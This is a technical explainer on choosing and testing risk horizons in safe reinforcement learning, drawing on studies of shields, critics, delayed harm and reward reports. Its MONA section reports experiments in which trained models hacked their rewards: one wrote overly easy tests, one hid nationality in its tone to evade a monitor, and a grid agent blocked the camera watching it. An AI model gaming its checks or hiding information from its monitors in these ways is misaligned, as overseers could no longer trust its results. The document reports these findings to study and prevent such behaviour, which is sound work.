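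Short horizons can have large errors too. An agent that simulates only a few steps relies on a learned estimate of all later reward, and that estimate may be too high. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), agents trained on recorded data with simulations of 3 or 10 steps failed badly on most datasets. A fixed length of 256 steps was often competitive, though adjusting the length did better overall. These experiments concerned reward, but they show that a shorter simulation is not always more accurate.

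### Telling real risk from bad estimates

Avoiding a real danger can also lower return, so a drop in return does not prove that N is too long. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes a vehicle with unpredictable movements that must reach a goal without running out of fuel. A shield sends it back to recharge before it strays too far. In very short episodes, a vehicle without the shield did better, often reaching the goal in under 13 steps, but it risked running out of fuel, and a better risk estimate would not remove that danger. The difference faded in longer episodes, which gave the shielded vehicle time for several attempts.

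If the estimate comes with a range, the designer can see how much of the caution is due to uncertainty. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an action whose risk lies somewhere between 10 and 30 percent, under a limit of 20 percent. A "robust" shield assumes the highest risk and blocks the action, while an "optimistic" one assumes the lowest and allows it. If both shields block an action, the data support the caution. If only the robust shield blocks it, more data might show the action to be acceptable, but a shield that is too strict can stop the agent from collecting those data.

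A longer horizon widens the range of possible total risk, even when the uncertainty about each step stays the same. If the risk per step is between 1 and 3 percent, the total risk is between 10 and 26 percent over ten steps and between 26 and 60 percent over 30 steps.

*Safeguarded Progress* contains an experiment that separates the effects of bad estimates from those of strict risk limits. An agent with a fixed risk horizon of two steps had to cross a narrow bridge on a slippery grid. The researchers varied the agent's initial belief about slipping and the highest risk it would accept. They averaged the results over ten agents.

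| Initial beliefs | Risk threshold | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421 | 1.1 |
| Too pessimistic | 0.01 | 500 | 385 | 0.5 |
| No information | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506 | 418 |
| No information | 0.33 | 500 | 404 | 54 |

The pessimistic agent believed that a step away from danger had a 6.25 percent chance of ending in an unsafe state, when the true figure was 1 percent. This made it very safe, but an agent with accurate beliefs and a stricter threshold was almost as safe and crossed more often. The designer is better off correcting the estimate and then choosing the threshold deliberately.

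The agent with no information and a threshold of 0.01 was cautious but still unsafe. Near danger, every action looked too risky, so it picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, it judged that action the safest and repeated it on every later visit. One agent stayed in the same square until it slipped off. The horizon was very short, at two steps, and the same agent learned to cross within about 200 episodes when the threshold was 0.33, so its few crossings at 0.01 don't show that the horizon was too long.

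In a simulator, the designer can also compare predictions with what happens next. Ju and colleagues did this with a version of their safety critic that relied on a standard model of the robot. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the model sometimes predicted a sharp drop in safety when the next state was almost as safe as the current one, and the filter corrected actions that needed no correction. They preferred a version that learned the effect of each action from recorded data. It coped better with pushes, but worse with frequent random errors in the robot's actions.

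How a critic is trained can also add caution. Ju and colleagues draw 80 percent of each training batch from runs that led to a failure, to keep the critic's predictions of rare falls from degrading. If only 5 percent of states are really followed by a fall, a critic trained on that mix without a correction would estimate a true risk of 1 percent as about 43 percent. The lower weight on distant failures offsets some of this overestimate. Ju and colleagues also combine five critics and rely mainly on the highest risk estimate. If the critics' estimates differ more for distant events, as seems likely, this adds more caution at long horizons than at short ones.

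### What the sweeps measured

#### A four-legged robot

Ju and colleagues ran the sweep that comes closest to testing how long a risk horizon should be. They trained the safety critic for a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with H = 1, 10, 25 and 50, using five random seeds. The robot makes 50 decisions per second, so the horizons ranged from 0.02 seconds to 1 second. They trained the robot on flat ground and tested it on flat and uneven ground, with either random errors in its actions or pushes of doubled strength, at a range of frequencies.

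The filter helped at every horizon. With H = 1, the robot was short-sighted, and its success rate fell more as disturbances became more frequent. With H = 50, it earned less reward than with H = 25, and in some conditions it also completed fewer episodes. The researchers attribute this to a critic that is harder to train and too pessimistic in unfamiliar conditions, which makes the filter intervene too often. H = 25, or half a second, was the best compromise. Its success rate was the highest or close to it over a wide range of disturbances, especially with pushes and on uneven ground.

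Some details weaken the conclusion. The paper reports success and return for the sweep but not how often the filter intervened, so the sweep does not test the explanation directly. The paper gives one safety margin and does not mention adjusting it for each horizon. A longer window makes the same margin stricter, which could account for some of the lost return at H = 50. The list of settings gives H = 5 instead of the recommended 25, so anyone copying the method would need to check which value produced the main results.

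The researchers also compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting when a humanoid robot will fall. When the robot was pushed on flat ground, their critic predicted falls 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for SafeFall. It missed 8 percent of unsafe episodes, compared with 17 percent for SafeFall, but wrongly flagged 7 percent of safe ones, compared with 2 percent. The methods differ in more than their horizons, but one would expect earlier warnings to come with more false alarms.

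#### Ten control tasks with one learned model

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on ten tasks with nine random seeds each and counted violations during training. When they varied the horizon, a single step was usually too short, because the agent could easily reach a state with no safe action left. In a task called obstacle, where a robot has to go around an unsafe area, violations fell as the horizon grew.

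In three other tasks (cruise control, driving a car up a hill, and noisy driving), very long horizons made the agents less productive and also led to more violations. The researchers explain that model errors accumulated until the check was so cautious that no sequence of actions passed it, as in the example of the car that cannot brake. SPICE then had to use a simple backup controller, which was not always safe.

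The SPICE researchers settled on a horizon of five steps for all the tasks, which gave good safety in most of them, and they say tuning the horizon for each task could do better. The cruise control task suggests that the best horizon in a sweep may still be too short for the task. With five steps, SPICE had 286 violations there, while a version that used a neural network to predict long-term safety had 137. The researchers suggest that the network may catch harm beyond SPICE's window, although errors in SPICE's simplified model could also explain the difference. If the cause is harm that occurs after the window ends, the designer needs a better model, since neither a longer nor a shorter window would help.

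#### Teams of robots

In *Co2PO*, Patel and Truong (2026) varied the look-ahead, H, of a warning system for teams of agents. Each agent predicts whether it will incur a cost within the next H steps. If the predicted risk is high enough, the agent shares its position and intentions with the others. The agents trained for 3 million steps with three random seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table shows averages over four tasks in which several agents jointly control a running robot.

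| Look-ahead H | Final cost | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.3 | 1,608 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 1,622 |
| 5 | 16.3 | 1,640 |
| 8 | 9.4 | 1,644 |

Any look-ahead reduced the cost compared with none, and eight steps gave the lowest cost. Cost rose between three and five steps, but this may be chance, because costs on individual tasks typically varied by 5 to 7 between seeds. Return rose by only about 2 percent from the shortest look-ahead to the longest. The sweep shows no sign of a horizon that is too long, but it didn't test any beyond eight steps.

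Patel and Truong also report that the number of tasks within the cost limit rose from four of seven to five with the longer look-aheads. The count of four is doubtful, because the paper's main results have the same average cost as the sweep's three-step row but show five tasks within the limit. The look-ahead controls when agents communicate, and a separate constraint limits the total cost, so these results are little help in choosing N for a limit on N-step risk.

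#### Two steps against three

The failure counts in *Safeguarded Progress* make its comparison of two- and three-step horizons look stronger than it is. The agent played a version of Pacman in which it had to collect two pieces of food while a ghost chased it. Each run ended once the agent had succeeded in more than 75 percent of its episodes, so about a quarter had to be failures with either horizon. The two-step agent failed in 77 of 311 episodes and the three-step agent in 68 of 275, or 25 percent each.

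The agent with the longer horizon reached the target 36 episodes sooner, so the longer horizon may have helped it learn faster. But with only one agent per horizon, a difference of that size could easily be luck. Both agents accepted a risk of up to 0.33, so much stricter thresholds could be tested to see whether they have the same effect.

### Running a fair sweep

The first value to test is the physical minimum, H* + 1, converted into decision steps. If this is 25 for a walking robot, the designer could test 12, 25, 50 and 100 steps. Testing 12 steps checks the calculation. If 12 works as well as 25, the estimated delay is probably too long or the agent is getting its warning from something else. If the largest value works best, as in *Co2PO*, the designer should test longer horizons.

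The threshold h has to change with N. If the robot is allowed a 10 percent risk of falling in a run of 1,000 steps, the long-run bound gives h = 0.0026 for N = 25, 0.0053 for N = 50 and 0.0105 for N = 100. These are only starting points, so the designer should try several thresholds around each one and measure how often the robot falls over the whole run.

The designer can then compare returns at equal violation rates. Suppose a sweep gives these results:

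| N | h | Runs with a fall | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.005 | 10% | 80 |
| 25 | 0.010 | 18% | 88 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 5% | 72 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 10% | 81 |

The longer horizon seems to lower return by 7 or 8 points at the same threshold, but the two horizons give practically the same return at the same fall rate of 10 percent. In Lin and colleagues' Safe-Push sweep, return and collisions both fell as N grew. Because they changed only N, the sweep doesn't show whether return would also have fallen at an equal collision rate.

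The designer also has to decide whether to retrain the agent for each value of N. *HaM-World* (2026) kept its trained models fixed and changed only how far the planner looked ahead, which isolates the effect of planning. Retraining also shows how N affects learning, but it can change several things at once. For example, Younger's model trains on sequences whose length depends on the horizon. Lin and colleagues' method uses N only during training, so testing a new value requires retraining. Agents with longer horizons may need more data, so the designer should check that every agent has stopped improving before comparing them.

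Measuring how often rare violations occur takes many test runs. To reliably distinguish a fall rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent, the designer needs about 430 runs for each setting. Those runs should be spread over several agents trained with different random seeds, because the designer can't measure how much agents differ by testing only one. Five seeds is a reasonable minimum, and more are better if the results vary widely.

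Tests under the training conditions may not reveal a bad horizon. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart in runs of 200 steps. The policy was safe in every run of that length, but in almost none of 1,000 steps. When a shield checked for a safe recovery at every step, the policy stayed safe in every run. A sweep should include runs longer than those in training, as well as any heavier loads, rougher ground or stronger disturbances that the agent may meet.

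If the agent has a shield or filter, the designer should report how often it intervened, how large the corrections were and how many were necessary. The designer can count the necessary corrections by rewinding a simulator to each intervention and letting the agent's original action go ahead.

Frequent interventions do not necessarily mean that a shield is too cautious. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020), an agent playing Snake won about 96 percent of games when a shield with a 15-step horizon blocked unsafe moves, compared with 54 percent without the shield. In the same paper, computing time grew exponentially with the horizon, so the sweep should record the longest time needed for a decision. A horizon is too long if the agent cannot finish its calculation before it has to act.

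### Reading the curves

With perfect information, the curve should rise as the horizon lengthens and then level off. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) describes this for a battery operator who earns money by choosing when to charge and discharge. A short "myopic" horizon misses relevant events. Profit stops rising at the "effective" horizon, and anything longer is redundant. Banerjee and colleagues' recovery planner followed this pattern, with no lasting gain beyond five steps.

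With imperfect predictions, the curve can fall again at longer horizons. *HaM-World* tested its planner on four simulated control tasks and found that the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, return on three of the tasks was 9 to 86 percent lower than at the standard six steps. These results concern reward, but SPICE's violations show that safety can also get worse when the horizon is too long.

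A risk constraint needs at least three curves, because return alone cannot distinguish a bold agent from a well-informed one.

| | N too short | N adequate | N too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | High, and a stricter threshold hardly helps | Low, and similar at nearby values of N | May rise again, especially in unfamiliar conditions |
| Return at equal violation rates | Low, or no threshold reaches the target rate | High and nearly flat | Falls as N grows |
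| Interventions | Late, large and often unsuccessful | Early and mostly small | Frequent, including many where no harm would have followed |

If the curve has a flat section, the designer should usually choose a horizon near the short end of that section, with a margin above the physical minimum. All the horizons in the section perform about equally well in the tests, but longer ones need more computation and depend on predictions further ahead.

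The sweep may show no flat section. This section should begin once the horizon is long enough to include the harm, and it ends where the estimates become unreliable. If estimates become unreliable after ten steps and harm takes 25, every horizon is too short, too inaccurate or both. One horizon, perhaps around 15 steps, will still give the best result, but it is a compromise between the two problems. The designer should then improve the model, add a learned estimate of later risk or provide a safe fallback before relying on the agent.

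### Why the best N does not carry over

The studies recommend very different horizons. Ju and colleagues chose 25 steps, Anderson and colleagues chose five, and eight was best for the running robots in *Co2PO*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) found that most of the improvement came from increasing the horizon from one step to two. In Thomas and colleagues' tests, ten steps worked slightly better than five. The steps differ in length between studies, and the algorithms use the horizon for different purposes.

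The best horizon can also vary between tasks when the algorithm stays the same. With longer horizons, SPICE had fewer violations in the obstacle task but more in the cruise control task. In *Co2PO*, looking eight steps ahead reduced costs for the running robots but did not improve results further in the harder tasks, where agents had to reach several goals and avoid hazards. A task needs fewer steps if harm follows quickly, and looking further ahead helps less if the task is hard to predict.

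Even on the same robot, new sensors or more training data can make longer horizons useful, while rougher ground can make them worse. The half second that suited the Go2 is therefore a sensible value to include in a sweep for a similar robot. At 100 decisions per second, half a second is 50 steps, which was too long in the original experiment.

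## Checking the chosen horizon and changing it in use

Even after careful tuning, an agent can cause harm that its risk constraint does not cover. Many designs include reward far into the future but measure risk over only N steps. Training can then favour an action that earns high reward and does its damage just after those N steps.

### Harm just outside the window

Suppose an agent runs a chemical reactor, makes one decision an hour and has a risk horizon of N = 10. Each episode consists of one batch. A normal batch is harmless and earns the agent 10 points after 2 hours. A batch with a double charge of reagent vents toxic gas in the 11th hour, and nothing can prevent the release once the agent has added the double charge. The batch continues after the release and earns the agent 50 points after 30 hours.

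| N | Reward discount factor γ | Value of normal batch | Value of double charge | N-step risk of double charge | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 9.8 | 37.0 | 0 | Double charge |
| 11 | 0.99 | 9.8 | 37.0 | 1 | Normal batch |
| 10 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 0 | Normal batch |

With N = 10 and γ = 0.99, the double charge satisfies any risk threshold and looks almost four times as valuable, but extending the window by one step rules it out.

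An hour after the agent adds the double charge, the release is ten steps away and the ten-step risk is 1. The neural-network algorithm of Lin and colleagues would have trouble learning from this. It scores an action by adding the immediate cost to the new state's nine-step risk and subtracting the old state's ten-step risk. The double charge scores 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, because the release is ten steps from the new state. The action in each later hour before the release scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Even with perfect critics, the algorithm would measure a high average risk but could not attribute it to the action that caused it.

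Lin and colleagues deliberately leave out distant harm to make the agent less cautious. That is reasonable if the agent can still prevent the harm later, but in the reactor it can't.

A short window can also encourage an agent to postpone harm instead of preventing it. Suppose the gas would escape in the eighth hour, but cooling the mixture at the start delays the release until the eleventh. Cooling lowers the ten-step risk at the start from 1 to 0, even though the same amount of gas escapes. With exact predictions, a window of at least H* + 1 steps would prevent both problems. The danger remains if the designer has underestimated H* or the delay has no upper limit.

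### Tests for delayed harm

An evaluation run that ends too early misses the same delayed harm that the constraint misses. Suppose N is 10, harm follows 25 steps after the action that causes it, and such actions are equally likely at any point in a run. Runs of 30 steps would include only 17 percent of the harm, runs of 100 steps 75 percent, and runs of 250 steps 90 percent. Evaluation runs should therefore be several times longer than N, and preferably about ten times the longest plausible delay.

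Testing should also include some runs that cover the whole task. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, identifies transitions between stages and the delayed accumulation of failures as additional risks in long tasks. Testing grasping, lifting and placing separately could miss both risks.

#### Planted hazards

A designer can test the edge of the window by planting hazards in a simulator. Each hazard offers a tempting reward and then always causes harm after a set delay. Useful delays are N − 1, N + 1 and 2N steps, which for the reactor would be 9, 11 and 20 hours. A harmless version with the same reward shows whether the agent pursues that reward when no harm follows.

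| How often the agent accepts the offer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Rarely at N − 1, often at N + 1 and 2N | The constraint works as designed, and the agent ignores harm outside the window |
| Often at all three delays | The constraint has little effect, perhaps because the critic is poor or the threshold too loose |
| More often as the delay grows, with no jump after N | The algorithm may be discounting risk instead of using a fixed window |
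| Rarely at all three delays, but often when the offer is harmless | The agent has learned about the harm in some other way |

The harm should not end the run or reduce later reward. Otherwise the agent may avoid the hazard to protect its reward, even if the risk constraint has no effect. The agent also needs training experience with similar hazards. Without it, a failure may show only that the agent did not recognise the danger.

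#### A histogram of delays

Planted hazards test only the delays the designer thought of. To find others, the designer can collect the violations from long runs and rewind each one to the last action that could have prevented it. A histogram of the number of steps from that action to the violation shows how many of the violations a horizon of N steps covers.

It helps to compare the result with an agent trained without a risk constraint. Suppose N is 25 and both agents complete the same number of runs:

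| Delay from last avoidable action | Violations without the constraint | Violations with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 steps | 180 | 6 |
| More than 25 steps | 20 | 18 |

Total violations fall from 200 to 24, but the constraint has prevented almost none of the harm outside its window, which now accounts for three quarters of those that remain. If the lower right figure were 40 instead of 18, the constraint would probably be pushing the agent towards delayed harm. In either case, the designer should lengthen N or find an earlier sign of the harm to mark as unsafe. Tightening the threshold would mainly affect the six violations inside the window.

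### Shortening the reward horizon instead

Another remedy is to lower γ, as the last row of the reactor table shows. At γ = 0.9, 50 points received 30 hours later are worth only 2.1, so the agent chooses the normal batch even though N is still 10. Shortening the reward horizon can reduce risk because the agent gains less from harmful plans whose rewards come late, whereas shortening the risk horizon can raise risk because less of the harm counts against those plans.

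This remedy works only if the reward arrives late. If the double charge earned its 50 points after two hours, an agent with γ = 0.9 would value it at 40.5 and choose it. Shortening the reward horizon can also backfire if the designer enforces safety with a penalty in the reward, because the agent then gives less weight to the penalty too.

#### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method that cuts the reward horizon to a single step. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. It targets hacks that need at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting the missing measurement.

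An agent that cared only about the next reward would be useless for most long tasks, so an overseer also rates each action by how much it seems to improve future prospects. The agent maximises the sum of the two:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\left[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\right]$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. The overseer can be a person or a model, but should judge the action without observing its consequences. Disabling a sensor brings no immediate reward and the overseer has no reason to approve of it, so the agent has no incentive to do it, even if the overseer has never thought of that hack. In the reactor, an engineer who knew about the gas could refuse to approve the double charge, however small N was.

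#### What the experiments showed

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same feedback for both. In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. The researchers first prompted the model to program badly so that training had something to improve. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

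In another task, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten text. By design, nationality always predicted the correct answer in the data. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. In one example, it described the same finances less favorably for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing the stated nationality had a large effect on the ordinary model's performance but not on the MONA model's.

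In the third task, the researchers varied the length of the reward horizon. An agent in a small grid world was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera and push in both boxes for extra reward. With perfect approval, a horizon of one step produced the intended behaviour, and longer horizons led the agent to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, an agent with a very short horizon often failed the task. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without reward hacking.

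For such intermediate cases, Farquhar and colleagues propose counting reward over the next M steps and adding the overseer's approval at the end. They warn that rewards beyond those M steps still affect the agent's future actions, which in turn affect its current choice, so the effect of M is hard to predict.

#### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent will generally earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because it does not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. For example, MONA's developers doubt that it could have produced the AlphaGo move that top Go players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025 they thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

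MONA also does not prevent harm that takes a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that hard-coded the answers its tests expected. Each step therefore has to be small enough that the overseer can judge it and the agent cannot do unacceptable damage within it.

The protection also weakens if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to hint at nationality in a way that influenced the copy, and the hacking returned.

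A real overseer's judgement would be less reliable than the perfect approval used in the grid world. A follow-up paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), replaced that perfect approval with approval from learned models. In the original experiment's published data, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5 percent of cases, while MONA led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9 percent. With Heath's best learned overseer, there was still no hacking, but the agent showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 percent of the time.

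Heath's result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has barely learned the task may not have had time to learn the hack either. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the low success rate to too little training.

### Horizons that change

Lin and colleagues studied only fixed values of N and suggested an adjustable horizon as future work, mainly to help the agent explore. In the simplest version, the braking car's controller could calculate N from the speed that a proposed action would produce, instead of always using the value for the car's top speed. With a decision every 0.1 seconds, the car needs N = 21 at 10 metres per second and N = 61 at 30.

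*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020) shortens the agent's horizon in a state as the agent visits that state more often. The horizon starts as far ahead as the agent can observe and eventually shrinks to one step. The agent estimates the highest probability of leaving the safe area within the current horizon and rejects actions for which this probability is too high.

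A simulated robot using this method crossed a slippery grid without entering an unsafe state in 500 training episodes. Without the safety check, 36 percent of episodes ended in an unsafe state. In a game of Pacman, the check cut the failure rate from 53 to 11 percent. But Hasanbeig and colleagues compared the check only with having no check, so the results do not show that a shrinking horizon is better than a fixed one. The robot could observe only two steps ahead, so the horizon had little room to shrink.

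Experience improves an agent's estimates, but it does not shorten the delay between an action and the harm it causes. A car that has driven the same road a thousand times still needs the same distance to stop. The method can use a one-step horizon later in training because the agent earns reward only for completing the task without entering an unsafe state. Once the agent has learned to estimate that reward well, those estimates account for harm beyond the next step. An agent whose reward ignores safety should not shorten its risk horizon this way.

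**The shortest reliable deadline.** Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning*, trained agents to estimate P(T), the highest probability of reaching a goal within T steps. The agent then chooses the shortest deadline whose probability is at least a share α of the best available:

$$T_\alpha=\min\{T:\;P(T)\ge\alpha\,\max_{T'}P(T')\}$$

Suppose the probability is 0.60 for 10 steps, 0.86 for 20 and 0.95 for 40. With α = 0.9, the agent needs a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so it chooses 20 steps, the shortest deadline that meets this threshold. A longer deadline is safer but slower because it gives the agent time to detour around danger.

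A designer could use this rule to choose how long a fallback policy may take to reach a safe stop. The rule would not work for choosing N, because N-step risk is never higher for a shorter window, so it would always choose N = 1. The designer should also set an absolute minimum, since an option that is 90 percent as good as the best one is still poor if the best one is poor.

**Shrinking near a safe region.** *Stability Properties of the Adaptive Horizon Multi-Stage MPC* (Mdoe, Krishnamoorthy and Jäschke, 2023) presents a predictive controller that shortens its horizon as the system approaches a region where a simple controller can stabilise it. The predictive controller plans for several possible conditions at once. With three possible conditions at each step, there are 9 scenarios after two steps and 59,049 after ten, so a shorter horizon can save a great deal of computing.

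The controller may shorten its horizon only if every scenario still ends in a stabilising terminal region. If the scenarios keep branching to the end of the horizon, one simple controller has to work for all of them. Mdoe and colleagues calculate a region for each condition and use the smallest as the common region. If branching stops earlier, each scenario can have its own controller and region. A plain N-step risk limit doesn't require a terminal region, so reducing N leaves later harm uncounted.

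*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shortens the effective horizon after a violation, as in the survival-based method described earlier. The agent then loses future reward, so this is closer to changing the reward horizon than to changing N.

An adjustable window can also drop a danger the agent has already predicted. Suppose that at step 100 an agent with N = 40 predicts harm at step 135. If N falls to 20 by step 105, the window ends at step 125 and the harm no longer counts. The harm counts again only from step 115, when preventing it may no longer be possible. Reducing N by no more than one per step keeps the end of the window from moving backwards. N should also stay above the physical minimum for current conditions, and the risk threshold has to change with N.

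### When to revisit N

Even a fixed N needs another look when the system changes. The examples below start from the car's N of 41.

| Change | Example | New minimum N |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Top speed rises from 20 to 24 metres per second | 49 |
| Load | Heavy cargo reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared | 51 |
| Control rate | The car makes 20 decisions a second instead of 10 | 81 |
| Delay | A new camera adds 0.3 seconds before the brakes respond | 44 |

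Better forecasts can make a longer horizon useful, but they don't change this minimum. If forecasts get worse, the designer may have to shorten N towards the minimum, or find another safeguard if even forecasts that short are unreliable. The designer should also review N immediately if a violation takes more than N steps to develop. If the algorithm uses N only in training, the designer has to retrain the agent and repeat the tests after changing it.

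### Recording the choice

The length of the horizon also affects people who had no part in choosing it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, treats it as a matter for public policy and gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car's planning horizon is too short, it may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, which wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively. If the horizon is too long, the car may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for a congested junction miles ahead, which could lead to road rage, worse traffic or accidents.

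Gilbert and colleagues argue that the right horizon length depends on the activity. In their discussion of systems that recommend social media content, a short horizon makes it hard to tell what users value from what merely holds their attention. With a longer horizon, the system could learn to predict when users are about to leave and show them something to keep them there, which might make the service addictive. As with MONA, this last concern is about a long reward horizon.

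"Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports" proposes that designers publish "Reward Reports" explaining choices such as the planning horizon and the alternatives they rejected, so that regulators can examine these choices and people can challenge them in court. Designers would update the reports as the system or its surroundings changed. The white paper's driving example is hypothetical, and it does not test whether such reports make systems safer. But a regulator could hardly judge a horizon of N = 41 without knowing how long each step lasts and how long the car takes to stop.

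The template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes the planning horizon as part of the system's purpose. For a system with a fixed risk horizon, the designer should give the reward horizon and the risk horizon separately. For the car, the entry might read: "The reward discount factor is 0.99 per step. The risk horizon is 41 steps of 0.1 seconds, based on a 4-second stop from 20 metres per second on a dry road. It is not valid for wet roads or heavy loads." The entry should also give the risk threshold, the other horizons the designer tested and the results for harm beyond the risk horizon.
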